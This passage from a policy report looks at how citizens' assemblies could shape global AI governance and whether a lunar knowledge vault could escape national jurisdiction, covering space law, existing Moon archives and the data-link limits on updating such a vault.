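Members of the Swiss assembly had more control over their agenda. They drew up eight groups of issues themselves and cut them to five. However, the EPFL AI Center organised and part-funded the event, and the centre's Marcel Salathé gave expert presentations on both days of the first weekend. One of the 20 proposals asks for lasting funding of AI research at institutions including EPFL. Members might well have asked for this anyway, and they rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people cannot easily notice what a speaker leaves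 out.

The Swiss proposals are mostly sensible. They include a federal AI office, a levy on AI providers whose products cause lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. But none of the published proposals would limit what developers may build, even though 63% of the people surveyed beforehand were worried about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable. In their preamble, members asked for limits on AI systems' power to make decisions by themselves, but they did not turn this into a rule. The assembly therefore provides decent evidence that ordinary people can deal with national AI policy, but little about red lines for advanced AI.

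One answer is to ask citizens only about the parts of a question that require value judgments. Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, which develops ways of gathering public input on technology, takes this view, as Andresen (2023) reports in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*. She thinks it useless to ask the public to design tests for AI models, but useful to ask which dangers the tests should cover. GAIA would divide the work similarly, again leaving experts to decide how strict a rule should be.

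### Members who cannot speak freely

A lottery weighted by population will choose many people who live under governments that punish dissent. In the 2021 assembly, China had 18 of the 100 places, and Russia, Iran, Syria and Cuba had five between them. Recruiters in authoritarian countries told Curato and colleagues that it was difficult to approach people at random about an online political event. Those who agreed may have been unusually bold or trusted more than most by the authorities.

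The problem is probably worse for AI than for climate. Several governments treat AI as a military and economic asset, so a member who voted to stop its development could appear to be working against national policy. Secret ballots would help, but the 2021 arrangements made secrecy difficult. Many members relied on a local host for a computer, an internet connection or translation, and the host was often present while they spoke.

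Leaving these countries out would be worse in another way. An assembly without China would exclude more than a sixth of humanity and one of the two leading AI powers, and Beijing could fairly reject its rules as foreign. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the members, hide their names and votes, and publish results by region only when the group is large enough to protect individuals. Outsiders would then find it harder to check that members were real and independent, which is a bigger problem for a body that makes law than for an advisory one.

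### Which decisions changed

Past assemblies have changed few decisions, and most of those were made by whoever had commissioned the assembly. The table covers the two global assemblies, the Swiss one, two exercises with AI companies and a consultation in British schools.

| Process | Participants and time | Output | Decision that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Assembly on climate, 2021 | 100 people from 49 countries; 68 hours over 11 weeks | A People's Declaration, first released at COP26 | None known in the negotiations |
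| Global assembly on climate and food, early 2026 | 105 people; more than 40 hours | Policy recommendations | None known |
| Swiss assembly on AI, November 2025 | 40 people; four days | 20 proposals | None named in the final report |
| OpenAI and Collective Intelligence Project, June 2023 | Members of the US public, online | A ranked list of AI risks | None reported |
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans, online | Principles for a chatbot | One principle added to later models |
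| UK Department for Education, 2025 | More than 1,000 students; six weeks | Views on AI in classrooms | Changes to government standards for AI in schools |

Guterres praised the 2021 assembly as a practical way to "accelerate action through solidarity and people power", according to Diplomatic Courier's *How the UN's Summit of the Future Could Be a Turning Point*. Curato and her colleagues report effects mostly on members' lives and on interest in the method. Influencing the negotiations proved difficult, and the organisers' idea of what impact they wanted shifted during the first year.

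Organisers linked its successor, an assembly on food, to COP30, the summit that Brazil hosted in November 2025, but the members met only after the summit had ended. Global Citizens' Assembly's *People in the Lead* announced that Brazil's presidency would invite a permanent assembly to report to later climate talks in Bonn and at COP31. Such an invitation is useful, but negotiators remain free to ignore what the assembly reports.

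The school consultation is the clearest success in the table, though the account comes from Davies, whose organisation worked on it. Teachers used a toolkit to run class discussions, and students stressed the importance of their relationships with teachers. The department had asked for their views and already had the power to act on them.

AI companies can also act on what the public tells them. The Collective Intelligence Project runs *alignment assemblies*, which are meant to bring AI into line with public values. The project and OpenAI intended their 2023 ranking of risks to inform model tests and release decisions, but Andresen names no decision that it changed. In 2025 OpenAI did edit parts of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, after collecting the views of about 1,000 people. Those people answered individually and did not deliberate.

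*Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (2024) singles out two pilots as promising, Anthropic's exercise and Meta's Community Forums. Anthropic trained an experimental model on principles that the public had proposed and voted on. It later added one of them, on respect for the rights of disabled people, to the written principles for its commercial models. Meta consulted more than 1,500 people in four countries about generative AI in 2023 and treated the results as advice.

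These effects are real but small, and the companies chose the questions. None of the exercises let the public decide whether a company should train its next model. A company could in principle bind itself further. Meta already accepts rulings from its Oversight Board, an outside panel, on whether particular posts stay up, but it treats the board's advice on general policy as optional. A company that let outsiders stop a product worth billions would be making a much larger concession, and its rivals would have no duty to do the same.

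### Ireland and France

Ireland is the usual example of a country where assemblies led to binding law. Its Convention on the Constitution, made up of 66 citizens chosen at random, 33 politicians and a chair, recommended allowing same-sex marriage in 2013, and 62% of voters approved it in a 2015 referendum. A later Citizens' Assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended that parliament be free to legalise abortion, and 66% of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban in 2018.

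The assembly did not bind anybody in either case. The government and parliament chose to call the referendums, and the voters decided. On the day they approved same-sex marriage, voters rejected by 73% to 27% a lower minimum age for presidents, which the convention had also supported. Leaving the decision to voters answers Lafont's objection quite well, because nobody had to defer to the assembly. It is also the hardest part of the Irish model to copy globally, since there is no world electorate and no world constitution to amend. Willing countries could each hold a referendum on the same text, but a "yes" would bind only those countries.

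The recommendations of France's climate convention were not binding, although One Project describes them that way. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised that the proposals of its 150 randomly selected citizens would go "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulation. This promise was political and could not legally bind parliament, because the French constitution forbids binding instructions to its members. When the convention delivered 149 proposals in June 2020, Macron rejected three almost at once, including a tax on company dividends.

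Ministers and parliament weakened many of the convention's other proposals. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the 2021 law set the limit at two and a half. In February 2021 the members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had taken up their proposals. The convention still had a good deal of influence, probably more than any global assembly has had, and parts of its work became law. But its proposals were weakened even though the president had convened it and publicly promised to respect its work, so a promise from governments that merely tolerate a global assembly should not inspire much confidence.

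The two cases suggest that an assembly could bind governments in a more modest way. Governments could commit in advance to a procedure, such as holding a vote on each proposal by a fixed date and publishing reasons for any refusal. They would keep the final decision but could not quietly let the proposals drop. A treaty requiring this would be much easier to sign than one that gave the assembly the power to make law.

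### Whether states and companies would obey

States would need some agreement on what AI rules are for, and at present they have little. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal analysis of statements to the July Dialogue, found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. The statement from the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan's or Türkiye's. Many participants called for some minimum level of governance, but their statements offered little on where states might agree on rules to stop AI development from threatening peace and security. Access to the technology was the theme most likely to produce commitments.

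Davies and his co-authors think that public participation can break this kind of deadlock between governments and companies. There is some sense in this, because a proposal from ordinary citizens does not come from a rival power. Ireland's politicians had avoided abortion for years, and the assembly gave them a way to take it up. But those politicians were accountable to the same public from which the assembly's members came. A government that did not intend to limit its own AI programme would have little to fear from disappointing 100 people, most of them living abroad.

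Companies are in some ways easier to bind than governments, because they usually obey a law that a government enforces, wherever the rule came from. Under One Project's plan, it is uncertain whether the governments that control the chips would enforce the rules, since they might have to act against their own most valuable companies.

### Weeks of deliberation, months between models

Assemblies are slow compared with AI development, though deliberation is only part of the delay. The Swiss members deliberated for four days over two weekends in November 2025, and the organisers published the final report in February 2026. The 2021 assembly met for 11 weeks, after a location lottery in July and months of recruitment. One Project's target of a few weeks might be realistic for a permanent assembly that has already recruited and briefed its members.

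Giving an assembly's recommendations legal force takes much longer than drafting them. Ireland's assembly began discussing abortion in November 2016 and voted the following April, but the referendum came in May 2018, 18 months after the discussions began. Developers now release new AI models every few months, so several generations could appear in that time. A rule written for one model would be out of date before it took effect.

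An assembly could avoid much of this by ruling on what AI systems may do. A ban on helping untrained people make biological weapons would still apply when a new model came out, although experts would have to keep revising their tests for it. In an emergency, somebody else would have to act first and let the assembly review the decision afterwards, much as parliaments review emergency powers.

AI tools could also save time, for instance by translating discussions live. Chwalisz and colleagues support some of these uses but warn against having a language model summarize a transcript and then presenting the summary to the group as the group's own view. Members would miss out on working towards agreement themselves. In an assembly on AI, the summarizing software might also come from the companies the assembly was meant to regulate.

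### Citizens and the UN talks of July 2026

The Citizens' Track is the most serious attempt so far to connect citizens' deliberation with global decisions on AI. *The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat* (Davies and Colom, 2025) argued for it soon after the UN launched the Dialogue, citing lessons from decades of climate talks. A formal submission followed in spring 2026.

The submission did not ask for binding power. It proposed that the first Dialogue display the results of existing public discussions, let local groups question experts by live video, and invite assemblies around the world to send their conclusions to the next meeting. Later Dialogues would reserve places on the agenda for a transnational assembly and track how public input had shaped the discussion. Affected communities would help check whether governments kept any commitments they made.

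Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The campaigners held their launch alongside it, but the governments gave them no formal role. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of agreement that the co-chairs identified: AI's promise and risks, unequal access to AI, human rights and child protection, and the need for international cooperation. The last includes "multistakeholder engagement", which could cover citizens' assemblies but doesn't commit anyone to them.

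On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue closed, the campaigners held a working session at the UN's Geneva headquarters. They were still looking for partners and for "docking points" in the next Dialogue, according to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). Participants in another session that day complained that UN-style processes let people speak without showing how their input affects the outcome.

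The campaign hoped hundreds of community assemblies would feed into the next Dialogue, but by the end of July it had no dedicated budget for its next steps, according to Connected by Data's *tim weeknotes* (2026). It scheduled workshops for September to design a toolkit for the assemblies. The next Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes it as a meeting of governments with the private sector, civil society, academia and the technical community, so members of the public chosen by lottery still have no category of their own.

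## Whether anything on the Moon can be beyond national control

A citizens' assembly depends on governments to carry out its decisions. It is tempting to think that a lunar archive, or knowledge vault, would escape that dependence because no country owns the Moon. But a vault could stand on ground that nobody owns and still be under one government's authority. People easily confuse three claims:

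1. No state owns the ground.
2. No state has jurisdiction over the object, meaning legal authority to apply its rules to it.
3. No state can reach the object or switch it off.

No country owns the high seas, but the country whose flag a ship flies has the right to enforce its laws on board, whether or not its navy could catch the ship. Freeman's *The impact of US-China strategic competition on the idea of space* describes how the superpowers came to treat space like the high seas after the first satellites passed over other countries without permission.

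### What the Outer Space Treaty provides

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, formally the United Nations' *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, had 116 parties at the start of 2025, according to UNOOSA's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025). The parties include all the major space powers.

Under Article II, no state can acquire any part of the Moon by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Even a country that ran a base there for a century would not gain title to the land beneath it. In September 2026, President Trump posted "The Moon Is Ours". Hindustan Times' *No country owns the Moon* explains that this claim conflicts with Article II. A formal territorial claim, which a social media post hardly is, would also fail.

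Article II mentions only *national* appropriation, but most space lawyers reject the argument that a company or private person can therefore own lunar land. A property title has little force unless a state's courts will uphold it, and a state that did so would be exercising the sovereignty that Article II denies it. Ari's *Race for Space Law* sets out a more serious dispute over whether the ban covers only territory or also extracted material. The United States, Luxembourg, Japan and the United Arab Emirates have all passed laws that let companies own what they extract. On that view, a foundation could own bricks it had made from lunar soil, but not the ground the soil came from.

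Article VI makes states responsible for the space activities of private groups as well as their own agencies. Private activities require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party", but the treaty does not define "appropriate". If a Swiss foundation paid an American company to launch a vault, Switzerland and the United States could each reasonably claim to be the appropriate state. A project with owners in several countries is therefore more likely to have too many supervisors than none, although each might leave the work to the others.

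Under Article VIII, the state that registers a launched object, called the state of registry, keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it in space and on the Moon. Ownership is separate from jurisdiction, and landing on the Moon does not change it. For example, the Soviet rover Lunokhod 2, which no longer works, has been on the Moon since 1973. In 1993 its manufacturer sold it at a New York auction to Richard Garriott, a video-game developer. Garriott owns the rover, but Russia, as the Soviet Union's successor, presumably still has jurisdiction over it.

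A state therefore has jurisdiction over a registered vault, even though no state owns the ground beneath it. Leaving the vault off every register would do little to free it from national control, because some state would still be responsible for it under Article VI. The same would apply to the lunar data centres that Musk imagines, which Antena 3's *Cine deține Luna?* mentions among the plans now straining the treaty.

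Article VIII has a gap. Its sentence on jurisdiction covers objects launched into space, while its sentence on ownership also covers objects constructed on a celestial body. If robots carved a chamber out of lunar rock and sealed it with bricks made from lunar soil, arguably no state's register would cover the walls, because nobody launched them. The vault would still not be beyond national control, because the state of registry would have jurisdiction over the robots and any discs or computers from Earth, and at least one state would have to supervise the whole project.

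Whether a state can reach the vault or switch it off depends more on engineering than on law. Article VIII entitles a state to control its object but does not guarantee that it can do so from 384,000 km away. Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026) points out that the treaty created no lunar court, police or inspectorate, but that a government can withdraw a company's authorisation. Withdrawal would stop a launch and could cut off a digital archive that needs a licensed radio station on Earth, but it would not affect a sheet of engraved nickel that had already landed.

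### The Moon Agreement

The Moon Agreement of 1979 goes further on ownership, declaring the Moon and its resources the "common heritage of mankind". According to Hindustan Times, it forbids any nation or company to own resources still in the ground and would have an international body manage commercial mining. The agreement also provides that building on or under the surface creates no right to the land.

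None of this would put a vault beyond government control. Under Article 12 of the agreement, states keep jurisdiction and control over their equipment, facilities and stations on the Moon, whether or not these were launched from Earth. Among its parties, the agreement would therefore close the gap exposed by the chamber of lunar brick, and states would keep control.

Few states have accepted the Moon Agreement. The United Nations' official record, *Accord régissant les activités des États sur la Lune*, lists 17 parties, which do not include the United States, Russia or China. France, Guatemala, India and Romania signed but never ratified, and Saudi Arabia's withdrawal took effect in January 2024. According to Antena 3, the leading powers did not want to share their technology or their future profits. The agreement shows what a stricter law would look like, but it does not bind the countries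 most likely to build or launch a vault.

### Safety zones under the Artemis Accords

The Artemis Accords have attracted many more countries than the Moon Treaty. The United States and seven partners founded them in 2020, and Vietnam became the 78th signatory in October 2026, according to NASA. The Accords are a political commitment to apply the 1967 rules in a broadly similar way, and they lack the force of a treaty. Astralytical's *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty* names Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands as members of both agreements, and Türkiye joined them when it signed the Accords in August 2026.

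The Accords do not loosen jurisdiction. SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal* (2026) lists their ten principles, which include the registration of space objects. The dispute is about ownership of the ground, particularly "safety zones", which are areas around lunar operations where normal work or an accident could harm another mission. A landing rocket, for example, throws up dust and stones, and the Moon has no air to slow them. A signatory that sets up a zone announces it and coordinates with others who want to work nearby. The zone should be no larger than the operation requires and should end when the operation does.

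Defenders of the zones argue that the zones put existing treaty duties into practice. Article IX requires states to have due regard for one another's activities and to consult before doing anything that could cause harmful interference, and a zone marks where other states need to consult. The Accords' signatories also commit to free access to all areas of the Moon. Jim Bridenstine, who headed NASA when the Accords began, described them as "operationalizing the Outer Space Treaty", according to International Business Times' *Who Owns the Moon?*.

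According to Freeman, critics worry that safety zones will open the way to a land grab, contrary to both the ban on appropriation and the right of free access. A Chinese military and aerospace expert quoted in Chinese state media likened the Accords to European colonists' enclosure of land. Rivalry explains part of this criticism, but American officials have had the same fear about China. Zakon.kz's *Названы несколько стран, которым на самом деле принадлежит Луна* reports that NASA justified speeding up its plans for a lunar nuclear reactor partly by warning that if China and Russia built one first, they could declare a keep-out zone around it.

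The disagreement is about what a zone requires of a country that never agreed to it. If China, which has not signed the Accords, drove a rover through an American zone, it would not breach them. It would breach Article IX if it had reason to expect harmful interference and did not consult the United States, but that duty would apply even without a zone. If China did consult and the United States still refused to let it pass, the United States would be claiming a power to exclude, which is very hard to reconcile with free access. On this reading, a country can lawfully use a zone to warn others, but it is doubtful that it can use one to keep them out.

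A zone with a radius of 2 km would cover only about 12.6 of the Moon's 38 million square kilometres, but it could take in the whole of a small crater containing ice. Zones around working equipment are supposed to be temporary, whereas a vault's builders would want it left undisturbed for centuries, and a permanent zone around it would look a lot like occupation. If the vault were a passive store with no operations to protect, any zone would be difficult to justify. Its owners might do better to rely on the Accords' separate principle of preserving heritage in space, though a new vault would not yet have any historical significance.

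The Open Lunar Foundation, a lunar policy non-profit, argues in *The Moon* that countries should agree on rules before anyone draws the perimeter of the first zone. This is sensible, since a state that has already built something inside its zone will have less reason to compromise.

### Four attempts at independence

The cases below include two real arrangements, Asgardia's satellite and Estonia's data centre in Luxembourg, and two possible kinds of vault.

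| Case | Who has jurisdiction | Who could obstruct it in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Vault owned by a private foundation and launched by a US firm | The state of registry, probably the United States | The US government, through licences for the launch and possibly the radio link |
| Vault run by an international organisation | The organisation, or a member acting for it | Its members together, and states that host its launches or ground stations |
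| Asgardia's satellite | A recognised state, most plausibly the United States | The companies that launched it and relayed its data, and their governments |
| Estonia's data in Luxembourg | Estonia controls the data; Luxembourg has agreed not to interfere | Luxembourg, if it broke the agreement |

The Arch Mission Foundation's Lunar Library is close to a real example of a private foundation's lunar knowledge vault. The foundation is an American non-profit, and its nickel sheets travelled on a lander that Intuitive Machines built in Texas and SpaceX launched from Florida. All three organisations were subject to US law.

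A foreign foundation would have more choice over which government had jurisdiction. Under the Registration Convention of 1975, only a "launching state" may register an object, meaning a state that launches it, procures its launch or provides the territory or facility it is launched from. Lawyers disagree over whether a state "procures" a launch when a private body based there buys one. If it does, the foundation's home country could agree with the United States to be the one that registers the vault, and the foundation could choose a home country it trusted. Shipowners do something similar with flags of convenience. But some government would still have jurisdiction over the vault, and the American company would still need a US licence.

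Governments may also supervise badly. The foundation's previous library was on Beresheet, an Israeli lander that crashed on the Moon in 2019. The foundation's founder later acknowledged having added tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, without telling the lander's makers. A government with jurisdiction over a spacecraft can do little about cargo it does not know is on board, but this freedom from control lasts only until regulators check more carefully.

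When an international organisation operates on the Moon, Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes both the organisation and its participating states responsible for complying with the treaty, but no single government has to be in charge. Intersputnik, a satellite communications body with 24 member governments, reports that it was the first intergovernmental organisation to accept the treaty's obligations. The European Space Agency had already accepted the Registration Convention and keeps its own register.

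Article VIII gives jurisdiction to a "State Party", but an organisation is not a state and has no criminal law or ordinary courts to apply to a vault. Its founding agreement would have to specify whose law applied, and could also specify who may alter the contents. If an organisation of 24 members required two-thirds of them to approve any deletion, a government that wanted a record removed would have to persuade 15 others. If a private foundation in that government's territory ran the vault instead, the government might need only a court order.

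Members could still agree to sell or close the archive. Governments founded Intelsat as an international organisation to run communications satellites, then turned it into a private company in 2001, and its satellites came under national licences. A vault would appeal less to investors, but its members could still dissolve the organisation that runs it.

Founding one would also take diplomatic effort. Alex Li, a lawyer who writes about space, proposes a UN authority for lunar mining (Li, in *Unifying Outer Space*), a much larger undertaking than an archive. In April 2026 the American delegation told the legal subcommittee of the UN space committee that the fundamental issues in space need no further binding agreements, according to the meeting transcript (United Nations, *Outer Space*). This is discouraging for Li's plan but less so for a vault, because a few willing countries could set up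 an organisation to run one without changing the general law.

Igor Ashurbeyli, a Russian businessman, founded Asgardia in 2016 as a "space nation" that people anywhere could join. Its satellite, Asgardia-1, was roughly the size of a loaf of bread and carried half a terabyte of storage for members' files and other data. It left Virginia in November 2017 on an American cargo spacecraft bound for the International Space Station. Asgardia called the satellite sovereign territory in space.

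That description has no good legal basis. Putting a satellite into orbit does not turn it into territory. Only a state can register a satellite under Article VIII, and no member of the United Nations recognises Asgardia as a state. The United States was a launching state because the rocket left from its territory, and it was responsible for the American companies that took part. The satellite burned up in the atmosphere in 2022.

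Asgardia could argue that the Outer Space Treaty's ban on appropriation does not bind it because it never signed the treaty. Many lawyers think the ban has become customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed. Even if Asgardia were right, and enough governments recognised it for it to register a vault of its own, the vault would not be beyond national control, because it would be under Asgardia's jurisdiction as a state.

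Estonia keeps copies of important state databases, such as its land and population registers, in a data centre owned by Luxembourg's government, so that the Estonian state can keep working if a cyberattack or an invasion disables its computers at home. This arrangement is called a data embassy. Ordinary diplomatic law did not clearly protect servers housed without diplomats, so the two governments made a treaty in 2017. Under it, Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's consent, and the equipment is immune from search and seizure.

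The agreement gives the data a lot of independence from Luxembourg but none from Estonia. No state owns the ground on the Moon, so a data embassy there would need immunity from the state where its spacecraft is registered. If Estonia's files were aboard an American lander, Estonia could ask the United States to promise not to inspect, copy or erase them. Estonia could keep a copy there without owning a spacecraft, but it would depend on the American promise as it now depends on Luxembourg's.

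A vault run by an international organisation comes closest to independence, if independence means freedom from any *one* state. The organisation could obtain immunity for its offices and ground stations, as in the Estonian model, and spread the stations over several countries so that no single country could cut the link. For a vault that nobody can switch off, the material matters more than the owner. A nickel archive needs no power or radio link, so even a state with full jurisdiction over it would have to send a spacecraft to alter it.

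## How knowledge vaults on the Moon would work

Designers of knowledge vaults have to trade durability against the ability to update, and their choice depends on whom they expect to open the vault. A sheet of engraved nickel, for example, can't be switched off, but nobody can add to it. The designs fall into three kinds. A *sealed message* is an object that its makers finish on Earth, leave on the Moon and never touch again. An *updated store* is a computer that keeps receiving data from Earth, for people living on the Moon. A *biological store* holds frozen cells, sperm, eggs or seeds from which somebody might one day bring back a species.

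| | Sealed message | Updated store | Biological store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Engraved nickel, sapphire or glass | Computer memory, with power and cooling | Living material in deep cold |
| Best site | A few metres underground | Beside a lunar base | A polar crater in permanent shadow, or a refrigerated lava tube |
| Expected lifetime | Millions to billions of years | Until the equipment needs replacing | Centuries for living cells |
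| Who could use it | Anyone who can reach the Moon and has a lens | Settlers at the base | People with a laboratory, on the Moon or after a flight to Earth |

The lifetimes are estimates, mostly from the designers themselves. The oldest archive on the Moon has been there only since 2019.

### Messages for a distant reader

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity’s Data on the Moon*, plan for the longest wait before a vault is found. They guess that if a catastrophe killed every human but spared other animals, another intelligent species might evolve in roughly 100 million years. Its members would find human DNA, a record of human culture and an account of how humanity died out. The account could help them avoid the same mistake, and in return they might recreate human beings. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this to an "acausal" deal,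 a bargain between parties who can never negotiate. Nothing would enforce the deal, so the finders could use the warning without recreating humans.

The same paper estimates that if some people survived the catastrophe, a new civilisation would arise after roughly 10,000 years, and underground stores on Earth would last that long. It proposes the Moon for the longer wait if nobody survived, because erosion and the movement of the Earth's crust destroy most things on Earth within 100 million years.

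Meteorites are the main danger on the Moon, which has no air to burn them up. The smallest wear away 0.2 to 0.4 mm of the surface per million years, or 2 to 4 cm over 100 million years. Stones of about a kilogram do more harm. Turchin and Denkenberger assume that these strike the Moon about as often as they strike the Earth, or once per square kilometre every 2,500 years. At that rate, a square 10 metres on each side would take about four hits in 100 million years and have only a 2% chance of taking none, so a lander left on the surface would be unlikely to last. But each stone would dig a crater only about a metre wide, so a small capsule buried several metres down would probably survive. Near the equator, half a metre of soil is also enough to keep the temperature steady at about −20 °C.

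Dense storage media tend to be hard to read. An M-disk, a Blu-ray disc with a glass coating, holds 100 gigabytes and weighs 20 grams, but its makers claim a life of only 1,000 years, and a finder would need a working Blu-ray drive. In 2016 the developers of laser-written quartz glass claimed that a coin-sized piece could hold 360 terabytes for 13 billion years at 190 °C, but they had recorded only a short text, and reading the glass takes sophisticated equipment. Text engraved in nickel or sapphire takes up more room, but a finder needs only magnification to read it.

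Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that the smallest useful message would be about 100 gigabytes. The text of the English Wikipedia takes up about 10 gigabytes and one human genome about 0.7. Because people's genomes are 99.9% alike, each additional genome can be stored as its differences from the first, which leaves most of the space for books and films.

To help others find the vault, Turchin and Denkenberger propose marking the site with an obviously artificial pattern, such as an arrow of at least ten craters. Each crater would have to be about 500 metres wide to be visible through a one-metre telescope on Earth, and making it would take a nuclear weapon or a projectile of many thousands of tonnes. One-tonne projectiles could make craters of 5 to 10 metres, but probably only a civilisation with spacecraft would see them. The warning would then come late, because a species that can fly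 to the Moon probably already has dangerous technology. Marking the site could easily cost more than the rest of the project.

### What has reached the Moon

The archives now on the Moon travelled as small extra cargo on other people's landers, and nobody buried them. The Arch Mission Foundation contributed to all of them. Its co-founder Nova Spivack calls the arrangement of the contents a "staircase of knowledge", according to Long Now Foundation's *A Lunar Library*. A picture primer teaches basic concepts, then microscopic text gives keys to thousands of languages and instructions for reading the digital files.

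| Date | Lander | Archive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Beresheet | First Lunar Library | Crashed at more than 3,000 km/h; condition unknown |
| January 2024 | Peregrine | Lunar Library II | Burned up over the Pacific after a propellant leak |
| February 2024 | Odysseus | Galactic Legacy Archive, with part of the Lunar Library | Landed 300 km from the south pole |
| March 2025 | Blue Ghost | English Wikipedia encoded in DNA, with a language primer | Landed in Mare Crisium |
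| Late 2026 at the earliest | Griffin-1 | Galactic Library | No launch by mid-October 2026 |
| 2027 | A commercial lander for NASA | Sanctuary on the Moon | Scheduled |

Arch Mission Foundation's *Our Missions* describes the first library as a 30-million-page archive. Long Now, which supplied its language records, counts just over 20,000 pages of visible text and 200 gigabytes of digital data. A finder with a good microscope could therefore read less than a thousandth of the total before needing to work out how the digital files were encoded. Astrobotic, which built Peregrine, said the second library held more than 60 million pages and would last billions of years, but it lasted ten days in space.

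Nobody has checked whether the first library survived its crash, but Spivack thinks it probably did because layers of resin and metal protected it. He may be right, since a DVD-sized disc has little in it that could break.

The Blue Ghost archive's use of DNA is a stranger choice. Arch Mission Foundation's *THE Pyramid LIBRARY (Firefly, 2025)* says the archive should last for geologic timescales and that its primer will help finders who lack 21st-century tools. But reading DNA requires a sequencing machine or an equivalent. DNA also breaks down with heat, and the midday surface at Mare Crisium is hotter than boiling water. An etched page would withstand the heat better and be easier for those finders to read.

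The next archive due to fly is a set of engraved nickel sheets called the Galactic Library to Preserve Humanity. Astrobotic originally planned to launch it on its Griffin-1 lander in late 2025. By June 2026 the target was late 2026, according to *Astrobotic unveils Griffin-1 lunar lander for NASA Moon Base mission*. As of 17 October, Spaceflight Now's *Griffin-1* (2026) still showed no launch.

Sanctuary on the Moon, a French-led project, is designed with more attention to who might read it. CNRS News' *Reaching for the Moon for the sake of humanity* describes 24 discs of artificial sapphire, each 10 cm across and 1 mm thick, in an aluminium container with a total mass of 1.4 kg. A laser engraves up to seven billion dots on each disc, enough for about 2,500 pages. The designers use mostly pictures and diagrams, so that anyone with eyesight and a simple magnifier can begin to understand them,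 and they define the metre, kilogram and second from physical constants. Four discs will carry the complete genomes of a man and a woman, and at least four will show UNESCO World Heritage sites. The discs hold only about 60,000 pages in total, but a finder could read them without rebuilding a computer. The team expects the sapphire to last several million years, far short of Turchin and Denkenberger's target, and small meteorites would remain a threat unless someone buried the container.

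### A store that settlers could keep up to date

Ezell and colleagues propose a lunar backup that people at a lunar base would read and repair, replacing the hardware as it aged, so it would not need a material that lasts forever. It would need power, cooling and radiation shielding, which they say engineers must still develop for large-scale storage in space. Solar panels alone would not be enough, because nights at most lunar sites last two weeks.

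Builders would have to size the store for future data as well as its starting data. For each type of content, let *q* be the starting amount, *r* the yearly growth as a fraction of that amount, and *d* the number of years until somebody replaces the equipment. The store needs room for *q*(1 + *rd*) if the yearly increase stays constant, or *qe*^(*rd*) if the growth compounds. The book collection would start at about 60 terabytes and grow by 6.7 terabytes a year. After ten years it would fill 127 terabytes with constant growth or 183 with compound growth.

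For the laser link, Ezell and colleagues assume a steady 622 megabits per second from Earth to the Moon, citing a 2013 NASA experiment. At that rate, sending a petabyte (1,000 terabytes, or 8 × 10^15 bits) would take 12.9 million seconds, or about 149 days of continuous transmission.

But the 622 Mbps that NASA reported was from the Moon to Earth. The rate from the ground station in New Mexico to the spacecraft was only 20 Mbps, at which the same petabyte would take 12.7 years. The crewed Artemis II mission, which flew around the Moon in April 2026, had a newer laser terminal. *Optical Communications for Artemis II Crewed Moon Mission* (Khatri, 2025) gives its capacity as up to 250 Mbps down and still 20 Mbps up.

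Engineers have had little reason to improve the upload rate, because lunar missions mostly send pictures and measurements home. A vault would justify building a more powerful transmitter on Earth and a larger receiver on the Moon. Uploading at 622 Mbps is a plausible goal, though atmospheric turbulence would still disturb the beam and neither NASA demonstration came close to that rate.

A real link would also have interruptions. Artemis II exchanged 484 gigabytes by laser in about ten days, according to NASA. That averages about 4.5 Mbps in both directions combined, and a petabyte would take about 57 years at that rate. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2026) explains that planners had originally scheduled the laser for one hour a day, and that it worked only when the spacecraft had a clear line of sight to a ground station. Its engineers believe the system could send down at least ten times as much.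 A fixed vault with ground stations on several continents should have fewer interruptions. Near the Moon's south pole, however, where both NASA and China plan bases, the Earth stays close to the horizon and hills can hide it.

Even if a vault had 20 Mbps around the clock, it could receive at most about 79 terabytes a year. The table applies that limit to the content Ezell and colleagues want to store.

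| Content | Starting amount (terabytes) | New data per year (terabytes) | Share of a 20 Mbps link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 60 | 6.7 | 8% |
| Journal articles | 84.5 | 4 | 5% |
| Films | 1,080 | 30 | 38% |
| Satellite images of Earth | 750 (one month) | 9,000 | 114 times the whole link |
| Genetic data | 8,700 | No estimate | – |

The slower link is less of a problem for the proposal than the 12.7 years might suggest, because it could carry every new book, article and film and, at first, still be idle almost half the time. If the output of all three grew at compound rates, it would fill the link in about 13 years. Daily satellite imagery would not fit through this link or a 622 Mbps one. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that imagery would have to wait for faster lasers.

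The starting collection has to travel by rocket because it is about 10.7 petabytes, which would take 135 years to transmit at 20 Mbps. More than four-fifths of it is genetic data, because Ezell and colleagues allow space for ten genomes the size of a human's for every catalogued species. Storing only the differences within each species, as Turchin and Denkenberger suggest for humans, might reduce the genetic data by nearly a factor of ten. Later bulk additions could also go by rocket, since a cargo lander could deliver a petabyte of M-disks, weighing about 200 kg, in days.

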